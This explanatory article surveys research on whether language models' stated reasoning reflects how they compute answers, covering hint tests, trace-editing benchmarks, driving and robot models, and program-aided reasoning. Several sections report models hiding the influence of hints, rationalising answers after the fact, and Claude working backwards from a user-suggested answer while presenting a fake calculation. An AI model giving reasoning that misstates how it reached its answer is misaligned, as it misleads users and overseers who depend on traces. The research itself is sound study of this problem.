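# Designing AI models whose stated reasoning reflects their computation

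## What does it mean for stated reasoning to be faithful?

An explanation of an AI system's output is faithful if it correctly describes what caused that output. Faithfulness matters most today for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can write out reasoning before they answer, and people use that reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. Sometimes the reasoning is plausible but does not describe what produced the answer. Some researchers try to detect such cases after the fact. Others try to prevent them by changing the network, the training or the format of the reasoning so that the stated reasoning cannot easily differ from the model's computation.

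### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the network turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them. The list at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the network, from input to these probabilities, is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Programmers don't write the steps inside a forward pass. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarizes research on the company's Claude models, a model learns its own strategies during training, and these are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for each word, which even its developers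 cannot simply read.

A model's reasoning trace is what it writes between the question and the answer. A free-text trace is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. When a user asks for the perimeter, a typical model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, and then that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

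The model can use such a trace to compute its answer, because each written token becomes input to later forward passes. It can write the 13 and then use it when it adds. But nothing in the standard design makes it do so. When the model computes the "30", it still has access to the question and to whatever its weights store about right triangles, and it may use those instead of the written steps.

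A structured explanation format, such as a checklist, proof, program or graph, fixes the shape of the trace in advance and divides it into parts that people or software can edit and check one by one. If a checklist has a known scoring rule, anyone can work out how the answer should change when someone changes "true" to "false". It is much less clear what should follow from deleting "using the Pythagorean theorem" from a paragraph of prose, because a competent reader would fill the gap.

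### Faithful, plausible and correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. Later work mostly follows this distinction. They give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program may be the worst case.

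Some researchers argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Known correct answers cannot test faithfulness either, because they reflect what the model should have done. An explanation can also measurably help users without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly lists utility, whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal, separately from plausibility and faithfulness.

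Faithfulness is also different from correctness. If a model gets a theorem wrong, adds the wrong numbers and writes down those steps, its stated reasoning is faithful even though it contains mistakes. If it retrieves the correct answer from memorized training data and then writes out the textbook derivation, the steps are sound and convincing but unfaithful, because they aren't how it got the answer.

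Jacovi and Goldberg warn those who hope to design faithful models that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Attention weights, which set how strongly a network draws on each input token, were considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will deviate from it on some inputs. They would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

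### Three conditions

Let Q stand for the question, T for the trace and A for the answer. If the trace carries the reasoning, influence runs Q → T → A. If the model also answers directly from the question, there is a shortcut, Q → A, that bypasses the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) turn this picture into three conditions in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*.

- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer, so H(A | T) is low. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the trace. It is zero when the trace leaves only one possible answer.
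- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the question adds nothing more about the answer, so I(Q; A | T) ≈ 0. This quantity, conditional mutual information, equals H(A | T) − H(A | Q, T), the drop in uncertainty when someone who has the trace also sees the question.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on T, so that changing the trace changes the answer. Transcripts alone cannot establish this. Someone has to intervene, which means editing the trace and watching what happens.

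Jia and colleagues want all three conditions because none is enough alone. A trace can predict the answer perfectly even if the model doesn't use the trace. Completeness holds trivially when the answers are random, because neither the question nor the trace predicts them. And a model's answer can depend on its trace even when the trace leaves out part of the question that also affects the answer.

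The formulas show that the first two conditions are closely related. Entropy cannot be negative, so I(Q; A | T) can never exceed H(A | T), and a trace that leaves no doubt about the answer is automatically complete. Any trace that ends with "so the answer is 30" comes close to leaving no doubt, however the model arrived at 30. Requiring necessity does not rule out every unfaithful trace of this kind. If the model settles on 30 early, writes a derivation to match and then copies its answer from the last line, editing that line will change the answer even though the earlier steps had no effect on it.

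Barez and colleagues use four criteria. Causal relevance applies necessity to each step, causal dependence applies it to the conclusion, and completeness means roughly the same as it does here. Soundness, the validity of the reasoning, has no counterpart among the three conditions, and Barez and colleagues do not strictly require it, since a model may really reason badly.

### A worked example

Suppose a model grades an essay against a rubric of four items, worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. In its trace, it marks them true, false, true and true, then gives a score of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If someone changes the second mark to true, leaves the essay alone and lets the model continue from the edited trace, the score should become 8.

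| Edit to the trace | Score the marks imply | Grader that adds up its marks | Grader that scores the essay directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second mark to true | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| First mark to false | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Before the edit, the two graders produce the same marks and the same score, so a reader can't tell them apart. After it, the faithful grader's score moves to 8, while the unfaithful grader's stays at 6 because it came from a general impression of the essay, not from the marks. A real model might also answer 7, or follow the marks on some essays and not on others, which is a good reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

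The marks also meet the sufficiency condition, because they add up to 6. They fail the completeness condition if two essays with identical marks receive different scores, for example because one is longer.

However, passing the test shows only that the score follows from the marks. The model may have marked the second item false because the essay lacks a thesis statement, as the rubric intends, or because the essay is short. Flipping marks can't distinguish between these reasons, because it doesn't test how the question shapes the trace.

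### How far ordinary models fall short

Free text rarely allows such an exact prediction, so researchers have often edited the question instead. In a hint test, they add a cue that points to a particular answer, keep the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether the trace mentions the cue. Barez and colleagues attribute the method to a 2023 paper in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the ordering. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

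In 2025 Chen and colleagues put an explicit answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. They also report a test by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one test and 59% in the other, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the hints and how mentions are counted. Jia and colleagues also found a wide spread between models. On hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

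All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. The figures show that the failure occurs and that its rate varies widely, but they are a poor guide to the rate in current models.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced that answer. Anthropic's researchers traced the features, or recognisable internal patterns, that were active while Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately, with no such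 text to imitate.

This example shows that a model can misreport its own forward pass. It is often cited against chain of thought, but the model explained its answer only after giving it, so it wrote no trace before answering. Another example in the same work bears more directly on traces. Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, which it could not really do, and multiply the result by 5. A user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The internal features showed the model working backwards from the 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, which its trace then presented as the result of a calculation. The same model's trace was faithful on an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, and there the features matched the written steps. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

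### Judging a single trace

A model's overall faithfulness rate does not establish whether a particular trace is faithful. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a test set of more than 1,000 individual traces from four models, on questions in logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful and, for the unfaithful ones, recorded the reason and the steps at fault. About 42% of the unfaithful traces were post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer that was already fixed, and about 58% were spurious chains, in which the steps look coherent but lack a real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

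Correctness was an unreliable guide to faithfulness. Of 1,183 traces, 605 were correct and faithful, 185 correct and unfaithful, 189 wrong and faithful, and 204 wrong and unfaithful. Judging faithfulness by whether the answer was right would therefore have given the wrong verdict on almost a third of them. The more accurate model also didn't always reason more faithfully. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% to Llama-3.1-8B's 75.3%, but Qwen had a slightly higher share of unfaithful traces.

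These labels are human judgements, which Jacovi and Goldberg rule out as a test of faithfulness. Shen and colleagues accept that the model's internal process is unobservable and use visible signs as a substitute. Their two annotators agreed closely, which shows that experts see the same signs but not how well those signs reflect the computation.

With that reservation, the labels can be used to compare automatic detectors. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) does this using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the released data, 233 of 340 unfaithful traces (69%) ended in a wrong answer, though by the original paper's counts the share is nearer half. A detector that only checked whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, at least as good as any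 purpose-built metric. Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, did better, at 0.782.

The results were worse when right and wrong answers were analysed separately. On right answers, the useful metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 and the judge scored 0.830. On wrong answers, which accounted for most of the labelled unfaithfulness, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge fell to 0.679. These results come from one benchmark and one judge, the models were mostly small and older, and the annotators could probably see whether each answer was right. Even so, the results give little reason to expect low-cost screening of traces to work well.

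One metric failed in an instructive way. It removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

(1/n) Σᵢ |P(A | T) − P(A | T without step i)|

Unfaithful traces tended to score higher on necessity than faithful ones (AUROC 0.349), even though a high score should indicate faithfulness because it means the answer depends on the steps. Angdembay and colleagues think that a model can derive the answer again without a missing step if it has really solved the problem, but not if its trace is a rationalisation tied tightly to one answer. Jia and colleagues found a similar reversal when they hid the whole trace from the model. Necessity is still a sensible condition for a system in which the trace is supposed to be the only route to the answer. Ordinary models have other routes, so using necessity to detect faithfulness in them can rank unfaithful traces above faithful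 ones.

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning trace leaves the knowledge in its weights, where the model can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore edit the weights. They split a trace into steps and, for each step, train a copy of the model to make that step less likely. They check that the copy still answers unrelated questions as before, then ask it the original question without any trace. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. This gives a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer may mean that the trace was unfaithful, but also that the unlearning missed its target or that the model had several valid ways to reach the answer. The steps that mattered most by this measure were not the ones that people found plausible.

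Because the altered model answers without a trace, the method tests only whether the written steps match the information the network holds and uses internally. A trace could pass this test and still play no part in producing the answer. The rubric grader has to meet the other standard, which requires the written steps to produce the answer.

### The case against hint tests

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network computes many things at once, so a paragraph has to leave most of them out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces in which a hint had changed the answer did not mention the hint, and they then examined those traces in other ways.

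They first applied other tests of faithfulness. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. For one model, the unlearning method found at least one faithful step in at least half of the traces it could evaluate. The ellipsis result is hard to interpret after the inversions of 2026, because dependence on the trace may indicate rationalisation.

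They also sampled 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For a hint worded as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra samples hardly helped the small models. This suggests that some but not all omissions are accidental results of brevity. The finding is of limited help to users, who normally see only one trace. The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall. The ellipsis and unlearning findings held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words, but the 90% figure still appears to depend on that judge.

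Their strongest evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. Let Q be the original question and T its trace, Q′ the question with the hint and T′ the trace it leads to, and p the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect, p(Q′, T) − p(Q, T), is the change from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect, p(Q, T′) − p(Q, T), is the change from swapping in the new trace while keeping the old question. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces never named the hint. The direct effect was often as large, and for one model it was larger on two of the three sets, so the hint also influenced the answer without going through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava show that a missing mention is weak evidence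 about whether any one trace is faithful, and that a trace can pass on an influence it does not disclose, but they do not claim that all traces are faithful.

### Useful without being faithful

Many of the practical reasons for reading traces hold even if the traces are not fully faithful. A monitor that scans traces for misconduct succeeds if a model writes down some part of a harmful plan, whatever else it omits. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend that people keep using chain of thought for communication and monitoring. They also discuss the view that a model has to write down intermediate results to solve hard problems, which would make the trace part of the computation. If so, traces should be more trustworthy on hard tasks than on easy ones, and researchers would have to check faithfulness task by task.

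They object to arguments that depend on more than this. They took the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how heavily they relied on the reasoning as an explanation. In 15.2% of the papers, the traces served as explanations for readers but nothing else depended on them. Another 21.7% built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 14 of 37 among papers on autonomous systems. These samples are small, and GPT-4o did the first sorting from excerpts, though the team checked the high-stakes papers by hand. A doctor can still learn from a textbook justification for a diagnosis that the model reached by matching similar cases. But that justification would hide a systematic error in the matching, and an engineer who relied on it to find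 the error would look in the wrong place.

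## Does a structured format make the answer follow from the reasoning?

In schema-guided reasoning, a developer gives the model a form to fill in before it decides. The form may be a rubric, a checklist, a database query or an execution trace, which lists the values of a program's variables line by line. In a guide for developers, slavadubrov (2025) credits the technique to Rinat Abdullin and explains that software can enforce the form by ruling out, before the model picks each token, every token that would break it. The model then can't skip a step or decide before the analysis. In *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025), Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz use forms whose fields are questions that direct the model to relevant information. They note that a reviewer can then find each conclusion in its own field instead of searching through a long text.

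The main attraction of a structured format is that users could control the answer by correcting the reasoning. A doctor who disagrees with one item on a diagnostic checklist, for example, could change it and expect the diagnosis to change accordingly. But enforcing the format guarantees only that the model fills in every field in the right order. The question is still in the model's input when it writes the decision, so it can get the answer directly from the question without using the other fields.

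### Editing the structure

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether decisions follow such edits. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule C turns the trace T into a decision, so every edit implies exactly one new answer, C(T). They ran twelve open models on four benchmarks:

- **RiceChem:** 1,233 student answers to chemistry questions. The model marks six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number marked true.
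- **AVeriTeC:** 178 factual claims. The model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about the evidence, then judges the claim supported or refuted.
- **TabFact:** 1,252 statements about tables. The model writes a query that would check the statement, then gives the query's result.
- **CRUXEval:** 788 short Python functions. The model writes an execution trace of 3 to 15 steps, then gives the output.

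The model first produces its own structure and decision. The researchers then put an edited structure in the model's reply, leave the question unchanged, and have the model write only the decision. They replace a wrong structure with the correct one (a "correction") or introduce an error into a right one (a "counterfactual edit"). In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so a model that follows it should answer 14.

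They report two main scores. The first is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches its own structure, A = C(T). The second, stricter score is the share in which the decision matches both the original structure and the edited one. The gap between the two scores is the share of cases in which the model agreed with its own structure but not with the edited version. They also report how often the decision matches the edited structure, regardless of whether it matched the original. The table averages their results over all twelve models.

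| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after it | Consistent both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact (table queries) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval (code traces) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Somov and colleagues report average gaps of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Their averages seem to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B, and including it raises the upper figure to 24. On code traces, that model was consistent before the edit in 74% of cases, but both before and after it in only 16%. It was the most accurate of the twelve models at predicting the code's output.

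Random errors can produce a gap even when the model always uses the structure. Suppose a grader always counts the marks on its rubric but miscounts at random 15% of the time. It will be consistent in 85% of cases before the edit, 85% after it and about 72% both times, which gives a gap of 13 points. Qwen-3 32B's scores on the grading task look much like this, at 0.85, 0.86 and 0.75. The largest model's code results don't fit this pattern, because its consistency after the edit was only 0.17.

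Scores on table queries were low for a different reason. The models often gave a result that didn't match the query they had just written, so there was little initial consistency to lose. The models did better when the researchers supplied the query.

### Breaking an answer and repairing one

Most models were more likely to change a right answer after a counterfactual edit made the structure wrong than to fix a wrong answer after a correction. The difference was clearest in grading and table queries, and smallest in fact-checking. This is a problem for the doctor with the checklist, whose edits would mostly be corrections.

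However, the comparison is imperfect. The researchers could correct the structure only where the model had got it wrong, and those cases are probably harder. A correction may also change several entries at once.

In one of their published examples, a model marked four rubric items true and gave a grade of 6, although the rule in its prompt implied a 4. After the researchers replaced the rubric with the correct one, which had two true items, the model answered 2. This answer matched the corrected rubric, but the model would still fail the stricter score because its first grade didn't match its own marks.

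### Three attempted remedies

Somov and colleagues first had an external tool make the final decision. The model still filled in the structure, but then had to pass it to the tool, which applied the rule C. Across eight models, the gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were mainly small models that struggled to write a valid tool call, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 0.26 in grading. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the tool experiment on fact-checking starts from gaps of 0.63 and 0.62 for two Qwen models, while the main results give the same models gaps of 0.41 and 0.17.

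The gap is near zero because the model only has to copy its structure to the tool, which applies the rule perfectly. In the grading task, the model turns its list of marks into a list of true and false values. In the table task, it is told to pass on the exact query it has just written. The test therefore measures only whether the model copies the structure correctly. It shows that the model and the tool together form a system whose decision follows from the structure, which may be all the doctor needs, but it does not show that the model itself has come to rely on the structure.

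Using the tool lowered average accuracy from 0.59 to 0.50 in fact-checking, from 0.49 to 0.28 on table queries and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code, but hardly changed it in grading. This is probably because a model with a poor checklist can still reach the right verdict from the evidence, while the tool uses only the checklist. The checklist had already lowered accuracy in fact-checking, where the models averaged 0.82 without one.

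Some evaluations already work this way. In *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, a judge model answers yes or no to each rubric item, and a formula turns the answers into a percentage. In the older WildBench, the judge reads a checklist but gives a single score from 1 to 10, so its overall impression can still decide the score.

The second remedy was a stronger prompt. One version warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to trust the structure over the question. The strongest version told it to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted common sense. The researchers call the benefits limited, based mainly on two models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 8B's stricter score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking.

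Their full results are more favourable to prompting. In fact-checking, the strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. In grading, Qwen3-235B rose from 0.70 to 0.86. With the same prompt, that model's accuracy in fact-checking was zero, where random guessing would get about half the verdicts right. The model had probably stopped giving verdicts in a form the scoring software could read, and unreadable answers are counted as inconsistent. On code traces, stronger prompts made almost no difference to the larger models.

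The third remedy was to train the two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other kept the original answer. On the stricter score, Qwen-3 8B improved from 0.52 to 0.73 in grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. Llama-3.1 8B gained only 0.02 in grading. It gained 0.12 on code, but its code results varied by about as much between training runs.

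Training seems mostly to have made Qwen better at adding up marks, which would account for much of the rise from 0.52 to 0.73. Its consistency before any edit also rose, from 0.63 to 0.86, so the gap went from 0.11 to 0.13. When the model agreed with its own rubric, it followed the edit about 83% of the time before training and 85% after. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92, but its stricter score fell from 0.31 to 0.29, even though the training rewarded following the edits.

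### Slips or shortcuts?

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational, meaning that the models try to apply the rule but get it wrong. Yet they describe the failures on code traces as active bypass, in which a capable model ignores the trace and works out the output from the function itself. They cite the tool experiment in support of both explanations, but it can't distinguish between them. A tool that applies the rule would close the gap in either case, because it both spares the model a difficult calculation and prevents it from answering directly from the question.

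Other results in the same work suggest that the explanation depends on the task. In grading, the larger models are about as consistent after an edit as before, which fits random slips. In fact-checking, adding a few sentences to the prompt raised Qwen-3 32B's score by 26 points. Those sentences don't make the rule easier to apply, so the model must already have been able to apply it in many of the cases where it hadn't. The fact-checking prompt could also cause confusion because, unlike the grading prompt, it doesn't state how the checklist answers combine into a verdict, so the model has to infer this from worked examples.

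In the code example, the model only has to double a 7. A model that correctly predicts the output of 71% of the functions can presumably do that, so difficulty with the calculation probably doesn't explain the fall to 0.17. But "bypass" may be too harsh a word, because the edited trace is false (adding 1 to 3 doesn't give 7) and a model that answers 8 has answered the original question correctly. It's not obvious that a good assistant should do otherwise for the user. Still, the trace isn't a reliable way to control the model.

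Two further checks would help separate slips from shortcuts. Researchers could sort the wrong answers the model gives after an edit. A shortcut should reproduce the original answer, while a slip should usually give a third value. They could also remove the student's essay and ask the model to grade from the rubric alone. If the model adds correctly only when the essay is removed, it is using the essay.

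All of this assumes a rule that determines the answer, and many real checklists have none. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines models that judge which of two responses is better. If each response passes a criterion that the other fails, and the rubric doesn't rank those criteria, it doesn't determine a winner. The models may pick one anyway, without stating the extra assumption they need. Their verdicts can still match a human's, so agreement with people doesn't show that a verdict came from the rubric.

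A fixed rule also can't correct for scores that raters disagree on. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* analyzes human ratings, with no AI judge, and compares each rater's choice with the winner implied by scores on separate criteria. The implied winner was the opposite of the rater's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the scores were the rater's own, but in 28.8% when they were the average of other raters' scores.

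### Agents that correct themselves

Agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps, usually write their plans as free text. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in such plans and had an agent based on GPT-4o continue from there. A second model compared the old and new answers, and Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness if they were nearly the same. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause global warming but still gave nearly its original answer.

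These rates probably overstate the problem, because the agent rewrote all the later steps. Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its earlier view. If it wrote this correction down, the final answer may well follow from the new trace, and readers could see how. Somov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the entire structure so that the model writes only the decision.

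The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The experiment reportedly covered 500 queries, but the overall violation rate of 77% comes from 30 traces, and the rates of 92% and 96% in two separate categories would need at least 35 traces. The contrast between mathematics and factual questions is still plausible, since a model can recall a fact without a trace more easily than it can do a long calculation without one.

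An unsupported step can do harm even if the current answer doesn't depend on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that an agent may store the step in memory and rely on it later, and argues for checking each step against the available evidence before the agent acts.

### Robots that reason before they move

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot or car. Some reason in text first. For these models, Q is the camera view plus any instructions, and A is the movement.

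Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a driving model that reasons in three fixed steps. It describes the scene (T₁), justifies a manoeuvre (T₂) and names the manoeuvre, such as "yield" and "lane keeping" (T₃). It then plots a path for the next six seconds. They define a faithful model as one that forms a Markov chain, in which each stage depends only on the stage just before it:

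p(T₁, T₂, T₃, A | Q) = p(T₁ | Q) · p(T₂ | T₁) · p(T₃ | T₂) · p(A | T₃)

The last factor contains neither the camera image nor the earlier steps, so the path can depend on them only through the named manoeuvre. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the camera shows. This requirement is stricter than completeness, which lets the answer draw on any part of the trace. No usable driving model could meet it with such short labels, because "turn right" doesn't specify how far away the junction is. The model the researchers trained still uses the image to plot the path.

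They derived five checks that a faithful model should pass, rather than trying to enforce the chain. The description should fit the image, the justification should fit the description, the manoeuvre should fit the justification, and the path should fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. They state that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the model could still compute its path some other way.

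To apply the checks at scale, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict the labels. Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check. The researchers then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The reward combined closeness to a human driver's path with Pinocchio's predictions.

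On about 20,000 new scenes from Germany, the resulting model passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded for the path but not for consistency and 57.5% for one whose reasoning was rewarded for resembling expert reasoning. The resulting model's average path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases as a judge.

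The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a leading open driving model. That is only about five scenes against three, a difference they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The test also changes the image rather than the written steps, so it can't show whether the path follows from those steps.

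Two other groups edited the trace. One of them, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, worked with a simulated robot arm that normally succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When they swapped the objects named in its reasoning but left the instruction alone, success fell to 76.5%. When they swapped the objects in the instruction and let the robot reason from it, success fell to 11.5%, and putting the correct reasoning back raised it to 59.3%. The reasoning therefore affects the movements, but the instruction also affects them without going through the reasoning. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below. They tested only ten tasks, from a set chosen because the camera image alone doesn't reveal the goal.

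In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that even similar driving models can depend on the trace to different degrees in different tasks. When they replaced the reasoning with mismatched text, the score for choosing a direction fell from 72.1% to 11.8%, but the average error of a plotted path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

They also trained a version that chose the direction first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation could not influence the choice. It scored 74.5%, better than the version that reasoned first. When the reasoning was more concise and better organised, the version that reasoned first came closer, at 73.9%. Reasoning helped the least-trained model, however, which scored 68.9% with it and 63.7% without it. For the stronger models, a developer who cares only about driving performance has a small incentive to put the explanation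 after the decision.

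## What if a program computes the answer from the reasoning?

In *Breaking the Chain*, decisions followed the structure much more reliably when an external tool computed them. Other researchers have built systems around this idea. A language model translates the question into code, logical formulas or a graph. Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, then runs this translation (the trace T) to produce the answer A.

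Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed this design as a way to make explanations faithful. Two other groups were having models write Python programs at around the same time, mainly to improve accuracy. One of Lyu and colleagues' examples is a parking lot that holds 3 cars when 2 more arrive. The model first splits the problem into smaller questions, noting which words of the problem support each one, and writes a line of code for each:

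```python
# 1. How many cars are there at the start? (support: "3 cars")
cars_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (support: "2 more cars")
cars_arrive = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_start + cars_arrive
```

A Python interpreter then runs the code and returns 5. It skips the comments, which are there for the reader. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues didn't force the comments to agree with the code, so only the code is certain to explain the answer.

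With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the method scored 72.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 63.3% for ordinary chain of thought. It beat three other prompting methods on eight of ten benchmarks. When the model had to state the answer itself after writing the program, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21.5%.

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to logic puzzles. The model only has to state the problem formally, and a solver does the reasoning. If a puzzle places a blue book to the right of a yellow one on a shelf of five, the model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes `blue_book > yellow_book`. The solver then searches for positions that satisfy every constraint. On these ordering puzzles, GPT-4 scored 87.6% with the solver and 75.3% with chain of thought. But on a set of simpler, artificial deduction problems, it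 scored 83.2% with the solver and 98.8% with chain of thought.

### What the guarantee covers

The design guarantees that the answer follows from the program. Sufficiency, completeness and necessity, the three conditions for faithfulness, then hold automatically.

This holds only if the program runs. When the solver rejected a formula, Pan and colleagues fell back on chain of thought. GPT-4's formulas ran for 79.9% of problems in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, but for only 32.6% of questions from law school admission tests. About two-thirds of the answers to the law school questions therefore came from chain of thought. Showing GPT-4 the solver's error messages raised the law school figure to 39.8%, but the solver reports errors only for formulas it can't run. In one case GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and produced a valid formula for the wrong problem.

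The guarantee also doesn't cover the step from question to program, Q → T. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this translation stage is still opaque. The model may have misread the question, or it may have worked out the answer in its hidden states and then written a program to produce it. In the extreme case, the whole program is one line:

```python
answer = 5
```

This program meets all three conditions. It determines the answer, the question adds nothing to it, and changing the 5 to a 6 changes the output. But it doesn't show how the model got the number 5 from the parking lot problem.

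A program can also compute the right answer from wrong steps. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check programs that had produced right answers. The workers rated more than 90% of the programs for math problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of the programs for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. One program correctly answered that Karachi was among Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

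A model could have started from the answer only if it can find the answer without running the program. Codex usually couldn't do this on GSM8K, even when it could read its own program, so most of its programs were probably needed to get the answers. This argument is much weaker for current models, which can easily solve such problems on their own.

### Training models to write graphs

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write executable graphs. For the parking lot example, the graph would have two constant nodes, 3 and 2, and an operation node that adds them. Software computes each node from the ones it depends on and returns the last node's value.

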